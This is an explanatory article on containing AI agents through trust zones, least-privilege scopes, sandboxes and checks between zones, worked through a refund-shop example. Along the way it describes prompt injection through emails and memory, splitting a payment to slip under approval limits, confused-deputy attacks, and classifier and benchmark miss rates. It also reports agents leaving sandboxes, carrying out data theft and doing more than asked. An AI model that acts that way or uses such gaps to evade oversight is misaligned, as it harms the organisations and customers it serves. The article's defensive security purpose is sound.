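# Trust zones, least-privilege API scopes and container sandboxes for containing AI agents

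## What an AI agent can reach, and why its reach is limited

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, running code or sending messages. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and pay invoices, which requires access to systems that a mistake or an attacker could damage. Containment means limiting what an agent can do, rather than supervising its choices. Most containment techniques are older than AI agents. Engineers group agents and resources that share security rules into trust zones, and control entry to and exit from each zone. They apply least privilege, giving an agent only the permissions its task needs, for only as long as it needs them. They run the agent's code in a sandbox, an environment that limits the files, processes and networks the code can reach. When an agent behaves suspiciously, they quarantine it by cutting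 it off from other systems while keeping its state for examination.

### Model, harness, tools and credentials

An agent's language model produces only text. It acts on the world through the harness, the software that connects it to its instructions, tools and execution environment. The harness sends the model a task and a list of tools, which are functions such as looking up a customer's record. If the model requests a tool, the harness makes the call, adds the result to the model's input and sends everything back. This repeats until the model reports that the task is complete or something stops the loop. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, warns that a harness does not by itself isolate anything. Isolation depends on the environment in which the harness runs and on the controls around it.

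Many tools act on services elsewhere that require a credential, such as a password, a long-lived key or an access token, which is usually short-lived and which the service checks before carrying out a request. A valid credential gives access to a system but doesn't establish which actions the organisation has authorised there. This gap matters less with human staff. OpenAI says that an employee who meets an unusual case can ask someone, and a conventional program stops when the input falls outside its rules, but an agent may find a way to continue, at the speed of software.

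An online shop might handle refunds with three kinds of agent: a mail agent that reads customers' emails, a case agent that reads customer records and proposes refunds, and a payment agent that issues them. It might run four copies of each, twelve agents in all. Copies of the same agent share a model, instructions and tools, so a message that misleads one copy is likely to mislead the other three.

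The mail agent doesn't move money, but anyone can write to it. An email might contain a genuine complaint along with a line telling the agent that the shop has already approved a large refund. This is prompt injection, which is text placed in what an agent reads that makes it follow someone else's instructions. It works because the model receives its instructions and the material it reads in the same form and can't reliably tell them apart. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies, gives the example of phishing emails whose hidden prompts lead a mail-monitoring agent to download malware. Web pages, shared documents and tool output can carry such text too. A company may audit the software that links its agent to an outside service and still not know what text will arrive through it.

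### Where the harm comes from

*How we contain Claude across products*, by Claude's developer Anthropic, sorts the risks into three categories. The first is user misuse, which can be malicious or careless, as when a user tells the agent to skip an irritating check or run a destructive command that the user doesn't understand. The second is model misbehaviour, in which the agent takes a harmful action that nobody asked for. The third is attacks by outsiders, who may use prompt injection or attack the harness and its surroundings by conventional means.

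Better models do not simply make the second category smaller. According to Anthropic, less capable models misread situations and make obvious errors, while more capable ones make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected ways to reach a goal, including ways around restrictions. The company has seen its own models leave a sandbox to complete a task.

Real cases can fall into more than one category. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code, the company's coding agent, with a malicious prompt. In 25 runs of that prompt, the agent carried out the data theft 24 times. The attacker was an outsider in the scenario, but the instructions came from a legitimate user. The model's defences depend largely on what the user appears to want, so there was nothing unusual for them to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits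 on the files the agent could read and the destinations it could contact would have stopped the theft. Such limits work the same way whichever of the three sources a problem comes from, which is a large part of their appeal.

### Blast radius

Risk depends on how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Anthropic writes that training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, while the potential damage grows with every new capability and grant of access. A year earlier, the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but such access is now routine there. Security engineers use the term "blast radius" for the harm an agent could still do within the enforced limits.

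OpenAI uses three more specific terms. An agent's *reachable surface* is the data and systems it can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can contact. Its *effective blast radius* is the harm that remains possible with security controls in force. Its *maximum completed effect* is the most consequential outcome it can produce before someone or something else must make an independent decision.

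Invented figures for the shop show how the three differ. A payment agent's reachable surface includes the payment system and every account that system can send money to. Suppose the payment service refuses refunds above €200 and limits each copy of the agent to fifty refunds a day. One copy can then lose the shop at most €10,000 a day, and four copies misled by the same message can lose it €40,000. If a member of staff must also approve each refund after the twentieth, one copy's maximum completed effect falls to €4,000. The blast radius stays at €10,000 because the shop relies on that employee to prevent the other €6,000 in losses, and a tired employee may approve all thirty remaining refunds.

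Financial harm is easy to calculate, but an agent can cause other kinds of harm too. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Having a person check each reply before it is sent does not undo the agent's reading of sensitive records or prevent disclosure by some other permitted path. The shop's case agent cannot issue refunds, but its blast radius may still be the worst of the three if it can both read every customer's file and contact outside addresses.

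### Supervision and approval fatigue

An alternative to limiting an agent is to have a person supervise it. At first, Claude Code could read files freely but had to ask the user before it wrote a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic found that users approved roughly 93% of these requests. Most of what a coding agent tries to do is harmless, so that figure alone does not prove inattention, but Anthropic also observed that users paid less attention to each request as they saw more of them. This approval fatigue appeared within weeks of the launch.

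Other evidence shows that user approval can fail, either because people approve actions without reviewing them or because the prompt leaves out what they need to know. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) screened 16 people before a study of permission prompts. Only three said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used the "Always Allow" button simply to make prompts go away. The sample is small, but *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found a similar pattern in 290 reports of agents' mishaps with files. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the agent's actions went through on automatic approval, often because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A request to run a setup script can look routine, for example, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.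 More diligence from users would not fix prompts that omit this information. The reports cannot show how often approval works, because nobody files a report when it does.

Habit also makes approvals hard to interpret afterwards. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, cautions that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. An organisation that widens an agent's permissions because users always approve its requests may be wrong to assume that those users trust it.

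The number of actions agents take also makes human review difficult. Docker's *17,600 Actions* calculates that people would have needed 147 hours to review every action the agents took in one 2026 security incident, at thirty seconds per action. The arithmetic is correct, though Docker sells container software and has an interest in the conclusion.

Experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it is working. They seem to have moved from checking each step to watching for mistakes, which gives some support to those who favor supervision. Anthropic regards this approach as natural but fallible, because it works only for users who know enough to notice a mistake, and it becomes harder as agents write more ambitious commands or work in groups. Office workers generally cannot judge a shell command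 as a developer usually can, so Anthropic recommends fixed boundaries for them instead of approval prompts.

Containment can also make supervision easier by reducing how often an agent asks for permission. When Anthropic put Claude Code in a sandbox that let it write inside the project folder and denied it network access by default, permission prompts fell by 84%. Users are then more likely to read the remaining prompts carefully. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that the benefit depends on how well the sandbox is configured. If the boundary is in the wrong place, the user sees fewer prompts but is no safer.

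### Why an enforced limit differs in kind

When people tire of approving an agent's actions, a second model can check them instead. Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier that sorts proposed actions into acceptable and risky. It blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and catches about 83% of the actions in which the agent oversteps. If misses were independent, an agent that overstepped ten times would get at least one action past the classifier about 84% of the time, since the chance of catching all ten is 0.83^10, or about 0.16.

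The same is true of training the agent's own model to resist manipulation. On a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, single attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.7, which newer models have since overtaken, succeeded about 0.1% of the time. The success rate rose to 5–6% after 100 attempts, with the attacker adapting along the way. The shop's mail agent is closer to this second situation than to a one-off attack, because nothing prevents a fraudster from writing a hundred emails.

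Defences of this type are probabilistic because they change how likely an agent is to attempt an action, whereas an enforced limit determines whether the attempt succeeds. If the payment agent's instructions forbid refunds above €200, a sufficiently misleading message may still get it to request €5,000. But if the payment service itself refuses refunds above €200, the request fails every time, whatever the agent intends and however clever the message is. OpenAI therefore separates enforced controls from advisory checks, such as a model that reviews proposed actions and recommends escalation. It advises companies never to rely on advisory checks alone to prevent effects that must not occur automatically.

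Enforced limits can also fail, but in a different way from classifiers. A classifier misses some fraction of cases, while a wrongly written rule misses every case of a certain type, for every agent subject to it, until someone corrects it. Anthropic reports that the widely used isolation software in its products held up, but that components it had built itself around that software failed. However, engineers can inspect and test a rule, and a repair lasts, whereas no comparable procedure exists for a language model's judgement.

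An enforced limit also blocks only what its designers thought to include. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested approval schemes for agents that make payments, including a scenario in which an attacker splits a large payment into pieces too small to require approval. The attack succeeded every time without a limit on the total and never with one, although the rule about single payments worked as written in both conditions. For the same reason, the shop's daily cap matters as much as its €200 ceiling.

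Rules of this sort will not catch every harm. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that did more than anyone had asked while staying within the workspace they had permission to use. The payment service receives the same request whether a customer deserves a €150 refund or a fraudster has talked the agent into issuing it. Telling the two apart takes judgement from a person or a model, so contained agents still need supervision. Containment limits the damage when that judgement is wrong.

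### Who recommends these measures together

The Top 10 for Agentic Applications (OWASP, 2025), a list of security risks, presents zones, sandboxes, narrow permissions and quarantine as one package. OWASP, an open community of security specialists, published the list in December 2025 with input from more than 100 contributors. The tenth entry, ASI10, is "Rogue Agents". *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the announcement by project leaders Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, associates it with misalignment, concealment and self-directed action. Microsoft describes it more broadly, as agents that drift or fall under someone else's control and then cause harm beyond their intended scope.

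In *Preventing Rogue AI Agents*, the software developer Velida reproduces the entry's guidelines and checks his own health-data agent against them. One guideline calls for trust zones "with strict inter-zone communication rules" and for restricted execution environments, such as container sandboxes, with API scopes based on least privilege. An API is the interface through which one program calls another, and a scope is the part of an access token that specifies which operations it permits. Another guideline calls for kill switches, the withdrawal of credentials, and the quarantine of suspicious agents "in sandboxed environments for forensic review." Forensic review means reconstructing from preserved evidence what an agent did, why, and under whose authority. Velida found that his project had narrow permissions and a container, but no formal zones and no place to study a quarantined agent.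 The lack of formal zones matters little for a single agent that can only read health data.

This advice belongs to the entry on rogue agents, ASI10. *Rogue Agents Vulnerability in LLM*, from the training company SecureFlag, explains that ASI10 covers what happens after an agent has begun to depart from its purpose, whatever the cause. Other entries cover how an agent goes wrong, including through prompt injection and stolen credentials. *Rogue agents*, a lesson from Snyk, another security vendor, says that isolation does not prevent the drift and only limits how far the damage spreads once drift has occurred.

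The Australian Cyber Security Centre gave similar advice in May 2026, in guidance written with the American agencies CISA and NSA and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The six agencies recommend that organisations separate high-risk agents into distinct domains, give each agent only the privileges its task requires, and use sandboxing while they extend an agent's autonomy in stages. They are less specific than OWASP about suspicious agents, asking for procedures to contain a compromised agent and rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly.

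Both documents are non-binding advice, and the agencies are more cautious than the companies that build agents. They would confine agents to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which arguably excludes a payment agent. Anthropic argues that organisations now lose enough by not using agents to favour adoption, provided that someone caps the damage. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an organisation lets an agent sort support tickets and connects it to an outside scheduling component without properly reviewing that component's privileges. An attacker takes over the component, gains access to the agent's account functions and then moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds, because the organisation had put no effective barrier between the agents.

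## Trust zones and how agents are assigned to them

The attacker in the agencies' scenario could move from one agent to its neighbours because nothing separated them. Trust zones provide that separation. A trust zone is a group of agents and resources that share the same security rules, with controls on what enters and leaves. Resources include machines, databases, credentials, memory stores and logs. Members that need different rules belong in different zones, and a group does not work as a trust zone if messages or files can enter or leave it unchecked.

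### Sandboxes, network segments, roles and secrecy levels

A sandbox limits what a running program can reach, whereas a zone is a group of things that fall under the same rules. The shop could run its twelve agents in twelve sandboxes and still have three zones. Sometimes the two coincide. *Secure Agentic AI Frameworks*, a design pattern for companies by Aurelius and Vitruvius, requires every environment in which an agent runs to be a security zone with explicit rules for traffic in and out. Even then, the sandbox enforces only some of the zone's rules. For example, the payment service, not a sandbox, enforces the payment zone's €200 limit on refunds.

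Many organisations enforce zones with network segments, which are parts of a network separated by traffic filters. But a zone can be smaller than a segment, or even smaller than a single machine. The Omega system in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) runs several agents in one virtual machine and separates them into nested trust domains. A zone can also extend beyond an organisation's network, for example to a payment provider's service.

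A user role is a set of permissions that goes with a job. Two agents with the role "support" might need different zones because one reads emails from strangers and the other reads only notes from staff. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) separates the question of who gave an agent its authority from the question of where its information came from. An email inbox raises both questions, since an agent needs permission to open it and strangers write much of what is inside.

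Secrecy levels control who may read a piece of data but don't indicate whether an agent should believe it. A stranger's email may be the most dangerous text the shop handles, yet a scheme based on secrecy alone would let every agent read it if it contained nothing secret. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) therefore labels all data for both confidentiality and integrity. Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted.

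### Origins in industrial control

The idea of trust zones comes from the security of factories, power stations and other industrial plants. According to the International Society of Automation's *How to Define Zones and Conduits*, one of the society's committees introduced it long before the first standards in the series now called IEC 62443 appeared in 2007. A zone is a group of assets with the same cybersecurity requirements, and a conduit is a group of communication channels that connect zones. For AI agents, the counterpart of a conduit is a cross-zone channel, an authorised path by which a message, file or request passes from one trust zone to another.

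The risk assessment part of the standard (ISA, 2020) sets out a procedure in which the organisation defines the system it wants to protect, divides it into zones and conduits, assesses the risk to each, sets a target security level for each and documents the resulting requirements. Risk depends on the threats, how likely they are, the system's weaknesses and the consequences of a compromise. Different zones can therefore have different targets, so a plant can protect its boiler controls more strictly than less critical systems.

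This method also applies to AI agents, but an assessment made at the design stage is less likely to stay roughly valid for an agent than for a pump controller. The controller normally does the same thing every day, whereas an agent's behavior depends on what it reads, and it may read something new several times a minute.

### The apparent conflict with zero trust

Zero trust is an approach to security in which no user, device or program gets access merely because of where it is or who owns it. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published by the US standards institute NIST, traces the approach to American defence work and to the Jericho Forum, which in 2004 publicised the limits of relying on a single defence around a large network. The complaint was that an attacker who got past the perimeter could move freely inside. John Kindervag later coined the term "zero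 trust" at the research firm Forrester.

In *Secure Multi-LLM Agentic AI and Agentification for Edge General Intelligence by Zero-Trust*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) likewise argue that defences built on trusted zones struggle in systems of several language models, because the models' abilities often exceed what designers expected when they drew the boundaries. Models that work together also give an attacker many routes from one domain to another.

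But Rose and colleagues still use zones. They call the area behind a checkpoint an "implicit trust zone", where everyone is trusted to the level of the last check. Their example is an airport, where passengers who have passed security mix freely at the gates. The checkpoint can't control what happens beyond it, so the zone should be as small as possible. They also acknowledge that most definitions of zero trust still refer to perimeters, such as micro-perimeters around individual resources.

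Defenders of zones can reply that a zone may limit an agent without anyone vouching for it. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026) describes a design with four trust zones in which the planner's zone, the one that may contain the language model, is explicitly untrusted. Software with fixed rules runs in a separate zone and decides which of the planner's proposals reach the tools. *AgentKernel* (2026) treats all of an agent's input as untrusted by default, including the user's instructions, and calls for a check at every crossing between domains. In both designs, an agent's zone determines what it can do but is no reason to believe what it sends.

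This reply works at the boundary of a zone but less well inside it. If the four copies of the payment agent can message each other freely, a message that misleads one can reach the others unchecked. The shop could put each copy in its own zone or also check requests within the zone, but either option means writing and maintaining more rules. The reply also fails if a service trusts a request only because of the zone it comes from, as when a payment service carries out any request from the payment zone without checking which agent sent it and for which order.

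Trust zones are compatible with zero trust as long as every consequential request is still checked individually. Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026) summarises zero trust as trusting nothing, verifying everything and assuming a breach has already occurred. Its three tiers, Foundation, Advanced and Optimized, are levels of organisational maturity, not trust zones.

### The AWS tiers

*AGENTSEC06-BP03 Establish trust boundaries between agents*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, proposes three tiers of zone: public, internal operational and privileged. The organisation first documents which paths between tiers it authorises. It then gives each tier its own private network or firewall group and attaches to each agent a list of the callers that may invoke it. When agents call tools, another set of rules checks the caller's identity and trust level. Automated checks raise an alarm if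 a configuration change opens an unauthorised path.

AWS warns against four faults, all of which the refund shop could easily commit:

- On a flat network, every agent can contact every other, so the mail agent has a direct path to the payment agent.
- Network limits alone are too coarse. The case agent has to reach the payment agent to do its job, and a firewall that permits the connection cannot judge the instructions that travel over it.
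- Some systems don't verify the identity of the coordinator, the agent that hands out tasks. Any agent that impersonates it can then give orders.
- An organisation may guard its customer-facing agents and trust all its internal ones. A single compromised internal agent then has the run of the place.

AWS names its own products for most of these steps, but other companies' networks and access controls can serve the same purposes. AWS gives little guidance on how to choose an agent's tier, beyond advising that tiers reflect actual risk.

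### Criteria for assignment

An agent's risk depends largely on how untrusted its inputs are, how sensitive the data it can reach is, and how large and reversible its effects are. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an agent have at most two of three similar properties within one session: untrustworthy inputs, access to sensitive systems or private data, and the ability to change state or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should act only under supervision, such as human approval.

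The test is easy to apply because each answer is yes or no, but assigning an agent to a zone also requires judging how serious its actions could be. Sending a €5 voucher and deleting a customer's account both change state, but the deletion is more serious. *SafeHarness* (2026) sorts tools into five tiers of rising risk: read-only, write, execute, network and destructive. These tiers don't account for the size of the effect or fully capture whether it can be reversed. The shop may recover a refund sent to the wrong customer, but it can't undo the leak of a file to an outsider.

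The criteria can also conflict. Sensitive data and large effects call for a zone that is hard to enter, while untrusted inputs call for a zone with few powers. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, recommends a rule from an online discussion: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. The mail agent should therefore have no right to read other customers' files or issue refunds, because a stranger who writes to the shop has no such right.

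| Agent | Inputs | Data within reach | Effects | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail agent | Emails from anyone | The email being handled | Sends a complaint form to the case agent | Public |
| Case agent | Complaint forms and customer records | Customers' files | Proposes refunds, moves no money | Internal operational |
| Payment agent | Refund proposals | Payment details | Issues refunds of up to €200, hard to recover | Privileged |

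The same language model could run in all three tiers. "Privileged" refers to the agent's powers and how strictly entry to its zone is controlled. It does not imply that the model is considered more trustworthy.

The case agent is the hardest to place. Its complaint forms originate in strangers' emails, and the customer records probably contain text that customers wrote themselves. Because it combines untrusted inputs with private data, it satisfies Meta's rule only if it cannot contact anyone outside or change anything important by itself. The payment agent's position depends on the format of the proposals. Little of the stranger's wording can reach the privileged tier if a proposal contains only an order number and an amount, but the wording may arrive intact if there is a free-text field for the reason. The checks on traffic between zones therefore matter as much as the assignment of agents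 to zones.

Meta says its rule does not cover agents' own mistakes, spam or excessive privileges, among other things, so an agent that satisfies the rule can still do damage. For instance, one that reads strangers' emails and can post publicly might embarrass the shop even if it has no access to customer records.

### An agent with the lethal trifecta

Suppose the shop merges its mail agent and case agent. The new agent reads emails from anyone, looks up customers' records and writes replies. It now has the three capabilities described in Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025): access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Willison, the software developer who coined "prompt injection", argues that an attacker can easily trick such an agent into sending out the private data. He would not rely on products that claim to detect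 95% of attacks.

No AWS tier suits this agent. Placing it in the public tier would put customers' files within reach of strangers, and placing it in the internal tier would let strangers' text into the tier that holds those files. The shop has to remove one of the three capabilities or split the agent again. The choice depends on the agent's job. An agent that handles complaints has to read them, so the shop can't easily restrict it to trusted senders. The shop could let the agent open only the record of the customer who wrote, which also follows the rule that David C recommends, or it could have staff approve each reply before it is sent, though that risks approval fatigue.

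Restrictions on outside communication are harder to get right than they look. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026), a mathematical study of attacks on agents, shows that private data can leave through an action the agent was going to take anyway, which a rule that stops every unusual message would miss.

Splitting can also make agents less useful. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body, notes this drawback when it reports proposals to prohibit agents from having all three capabilities at once. Willison's three capabilities leave out actions that involve no communication, such as moving money. Meta's version includes them, so it is the better guide for a shop that pays refunds.

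### Sub-agents created during a task

Some agents create sub-agents to handle part of a task. The case agent, for example, might start one to check a parcel's status on a courier's website. Nobody assigned the sub-agent to a zone in advance, because it didn't exist yet. Surapani and colleagues warn that sub-agents can have separate memories, independent credentials and hidden prompts, and that authority may drift as tasks pass down the chain.

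Sub-agents often inherit their limits from the agent that creates them. Aurelius and Vitruvius specify that a sub-agent should have at most its parent's permissions, so an agent with read-only access to files cannot create one that writes to them. This rule sets an upper limit but does not determine the sub-agent's zone. The courier's website is less trusted than the shop's own records, so a sub-agent that reads it should have fewer permissions than the case agent, perhaps only those of the public tier. It needs only a tracking number, not customers' files.

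The answer that the reading agent returns to the case agent is also untrusted. Aurelius and Vitruvius advise giving each agent only the inputs explicitly passed to it, and treating messages between agents like outside input. If the case agent instead copied the whole web page into its own input, it would gain nothing from delegating the reading.

### Memory shared between zones

Agents often keep notes from one task to the next. If the mail agent can write to a memory store and the payment agent can read from it, the store is a cross-zone channel, even if nobody documented it as one. An instruction planted in an email on Monday could reach the payment agent on Friday, after the email is gone. The Frontier Model Forum notes that memory can carry a compromise across tasks and agents.

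The simplest remedy is to give each zone its own store. If zones need to share one, each entry must keep a label recording its origin. In *PerMIT* (2026), the planning model receives only an opaque reference to an untrusted entry. The system creates a trusted copy only after it has shown the user the entry's exact text and the user has confirmed it, and the original stays marked as untrusted. Text planted in one session therefore cannot direct a later one unless the user confirms it, so the protection depends on the user checking the text carefully.

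Trustworthiness labels guard against strangers' text moving up into the payment zone. A shared store also needs sensitivity labels, because private data can move the other way, from the case agent's notes to the mail agent. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) requires systems to mark sensitive data when an agent reads it, keep the marks across sessions, and block tool calls that would send marked data to unauthorised destinations.

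### Fixed assignment and assignment that changes during a run

An agent becomes riskier after it reads a hostile email, even though its code, credentials and zone stay the same. One response is to restrict what the agent can do during the run, but it is hard to know when. *SafeHarness* disables destructive tools, and then network tools, when it detects an attack, but if it misses a hostile email, it leaves the agent's tools unchanged. The alternative is to restrict the agent after it reads any untrusted content, hostile or not. Kolluri and colleagues label the agent's whole context as untrusted from that point on and require human approval for consequential actions.

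Dongol used computer-checked proofs to show when such a reduction works. The proofs compare an agent with an imaginary reference agent that follows the same plan and reads untrusted text but never obeys it. The standard is that an attacker can get nothing from the real agent that they could not also get from the reference agent. An agent meets this standard, however easily its model is misled, if the system has revoked every tool that injected text could make it call by the time the agent first reads untrusted text. The proofs assume that the agent fixed its plan before reading anything untrusted and that nothing later restores the tools within the session. Revoking the tools after the read fails because the agent may already have acted. Restoring them while the old text is still in the context also fails, but starting a fresh session works.

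This restriction also stops the agent from using those tools for legitimate purposes. In Dongol's banking example, an agent that loses its payment tool when it opens a bill cannot pay that bill. A list of approved payees blocks fewer legitimate payments but does not stop a second payment to someone on the list. At a modelled support desk, banning the agent from replying after it reads an email would leave the desk unable to help anyone. The better fix was to have ordinary code, rather than the model, check the customer's credentials.

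Kolluri and colleagues report that defences with strict rules of this kind have lowered task completion by up to 30% on AgentDojo, a set of agent tasks with planted injections. Their own agent, Prudentia, can ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted data before reading it. If a harmless email lists ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. Prudentia reduced human intervention by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with an earlier agent under the same kind of rules. However, a user who endorses a hostile email also approves whatever the agent does as a result of reading it.

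An agent's powers can also grow during a run. Zhang and Lu (2026) argue in *ATrust* that fixed boundaries discard information the task needs, and report that CaMeL, a strict rule-based defence, completed none of the tasks on the AgentDyn benchmark. ATrust begins by trusting only the user's request. A small trained model then admits only what it classifies as relevant to the task from each new page or email. With GPT-4o, an older model, ATrust cut the success rate of attacks on AgentDyn from 37.80% to 4.37%, and the agent completed more tasks.

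This is a large improvement, but the boundary now depends on a model's judgement, and about one attack in 23 still succeeded. The method also works best when the malicious text is unrelated to the task. A fraudulent email to the refund shop is about a refund, so it might well pass a relevance test.

Whether a reassignment adds or removes powers therefore matters more than whether agents are reassigned at all. Software can safely remove an agent's powers automatically, but if it restores them based on what the agent has read, attackers can try to exploit it. *ClawSentry* (2026) lets its automatic scope checks tighten a session's limits but not loosen them, and accepts grants of further authority only through channels reserved for operators.

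Fixed zones suit the shop because it knows its agents' jobs in advance. The mail agent reads strangers' text from its first step, so it has no trusted phase when wider permissions would be safe. The payment agent can keep its payment tool because it never opens the emails. A general-purpose assistant may read a web page in one task and edit payroll in the next, so it benefits more from limits that tighten as it works. The shop's case agent should still start a fresh session for each customer, so that text from one customer's complaint isn't in its context when it opens the next customer's file.

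## What may pass between trust zones

The refund shop has three zones, and information must cross from one to the next for a complaint to lead to a refund. Sandboxes alone don't control what crosses. *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)* (Perot and Chen, 2026) describes a demonstration in which three agents run in separate sandboxes and communicate through a shared chat server. One agent accepts direct messages from any account and joins every conversation it is invited to, settings that Perot and Chen warn against using in a real deployment. The sandboxes protect the host computer, but they don't limit the requests one agent can send another.

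### Five checks on one request

Suppose the case agent asks the payment agent to refund €150 on order 4417. The AWS guidance puts controls both on the network and in the software that receives requests. A careful design applies five checks to the request.

**Network route.** The network has a route to the payment zone from the case zone but not from the mail zone. A request the mail agent sends directly to the payment zone never arrives, so it can't exploit a bug in the software that performs the later checks. Those checks can't offer this protection because each has to receive a request before refusing it.

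**Mutual authentication.** Each side proves its identity with a cryptographic certificate, whereas in ordinary web browsing usually only the server does. The payment service can then verify the caller, and the case agent's side can verify that it has reached the real payment service. Without the second check, an impostor could collect customers' order details, and checks on the caller would not reveal it.

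**The caller's identity.** A certificate often identifies a machine or a service rather than an agent. If the case agent shares a machine with a reporting tool, both may be able to use the same connection. So the request also carries a token that identifies the individual agent, and the payment zone verifies it.

The receiver checks each caller against a list, because a verified identity doesn't imply permission to call. The payment agent's list contains only the four copies of the case agent. The payment zone therefore refuses a request from the shop's stock-keeping agent, even if that agent has a valid identity and a mistake in the network settings has given it a route.

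**Tool-level policy.** An authorised caller can still make a request it shouldn't, so tool-level policy limits what it may request. The case agent may request a refund of up to €200 but may not change a customer's bank details. A gateway, a checkpoint outside the agent, can enforce this rule by inspecting each request and allowing or refusing it.

Tool-level policies can also stop legitimate work. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested a gateway with a strict list of approved payees on 20 pairs of banking tasks and planted attacks from AgentDojo, using two current models. No attack succeeded even without the gateway. The gateway blocked seven tool calls that served the attacker, but it also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, which cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 100% to 80%. Twenty pairs are too few for a precise estimate, but any business that pays new people will have this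 problem. The refund shop can avoid it by sending money only to the card that paid for the order, which requires no list.

All five checks depend on settings that people change. AWS offers ready-made tests for general mistakes, such as remote login open to the whole internet. An organisation has to write its own test for a rule like "the payment zone accepts traffic only from the case zone", because AWS can't know which zones the organisation has defined.

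### Counting channels and tracing paths

On a flat network, each of the shop's twelve agents can send to the other eleven, which makes 12 × 11 = 132 directed channels. If the shop divides them into three zones of four, each zone has 4 × 3 = 12 internal channels, or 36 in all. Two one-way cross-zone channels, from mail to case and from case to payment, bring the total to 38, a 71% reduction.

Each cross-zone channel counts once in this figure because all its traffic passes through one gateway. If the agents connected directly, each cross-zone channel would be 4 × 4 = 16 connections and the total would be 68. The shop would also have to enforce each rule in 16 places instead of one. Most of the 38 channels are inside the zones, and the shop could close those too if the copies don't need to communicate with each other.

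The count is less informative about influence. A mail agent can't send anything to a payment agent, but it can send a complaint form to a case agent, which can send a refund proposal to a payment agent. A line in an email can therefore affect a payment in two hops. One agent can influence another, directly or through others, in 36 pairs within zones and 48 across them. The total of 84 is only 36% below the original 132, and it includes all 16 pairs of a mail agent and a payment agent.

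The zones do remove influence in the opposite direction, from payment to case and from case to mail, but this depends on how the agents reply. If the payment agent replies to the case agent in free text, and the case agent does the same to the mail agent, all 132 pairs are connected again. A reply limited to "paid" or "refused" carries far less information.

Having fewer channels still helps, because the shop has fewer places to inspect and a compromised agent has fewer systems to attack. But the shop needs both of the remaining cross-zone channels to pay refunds, so it has to control what passes through them.

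### The confused deputy

The payment agent in this arrangement is open to the confused deputy problem, which Norm Hardy named in 1988. The deputy is a program that has authority and acts on requests. It is confused when someone who lacks that authority gets the program to use it for them. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu et al., 2026) gives an example from Android phones, in which an app without permission to read the phone's location gets the location through the system settings app.

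Agents readily use their permissions on behalf of other agents that lack them. Ji and colleagues showed that an untrusted search agent with no access to a door lock could get a trusted agent to open the door. In *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), every model tested carried out a harmful request when another agent made it. Those models are old by now, but the study suggests a general weakness, because the models seemed to apply looser standards to other agents than to people.

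The five checks don't catch a confused deputy, because they all concern the case agent, which is genuine and allowed to request €150. The payment service should instead judge the request by the authority of the customer behind it. Before paying, it can look up order 4417 and refuse unless the person complaining placed the order, the order cost at least €150 and nobody has already received a refund for it. The customer's identity has to come from the shop's login system, because if it came from the mail agent's reading of the email, a stranger could claim to be the buyer.

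These checks stop a stranger from using the payment agent to take money from someone else's order, but customers can still lie about their own orders.

### Rules for secrecy and integrity

Two computer security models from the 1970s give more general rules for where information may flow. D. Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula wrote the first in 1973 for MITRE, an American research organisation. It protects secrecy by barring information from flowing to a destination that lacks clearance for it. K. J. Biba described the second in a 1977 report, also for MITRE. It protects integrity, or trustworthiness, by barring untrusted information from influencing anything that requires trusted input.

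Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, combine the two rules for AI agents. Information may flow from a source to a destination only if

C(source) ≤ C(destination) and I(destination) ≤ I(source),

where C is the level of secrecy and I the level of integrity. A value computed from several sources takes the highest secrecy and the lowest integrity among them.

In the shop, the secrecy rule stops the case agent from sending a customer's file to the mail agent, which corresponds with strangers. The integrity rule allows that transfer, since the shop's own records are more trustworthy than anything else the mail agent reads. The secrecy rule allows a refund proposal to pass to the payment zone, which has clearance to see it, but the integrity rule blocks the transfer because the proposal derives partly from a stranger's email.

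Together, the secrecy and integrity rules can block all traffic between zones, including the traffic needed to issue a refund. This happens if the shop ranks its zones in the same order for both properties, with mail lowest and payment highest. The secrecy rule then allows information to move only up, from mail towards payment, while the integrity rule allows it to move only down.

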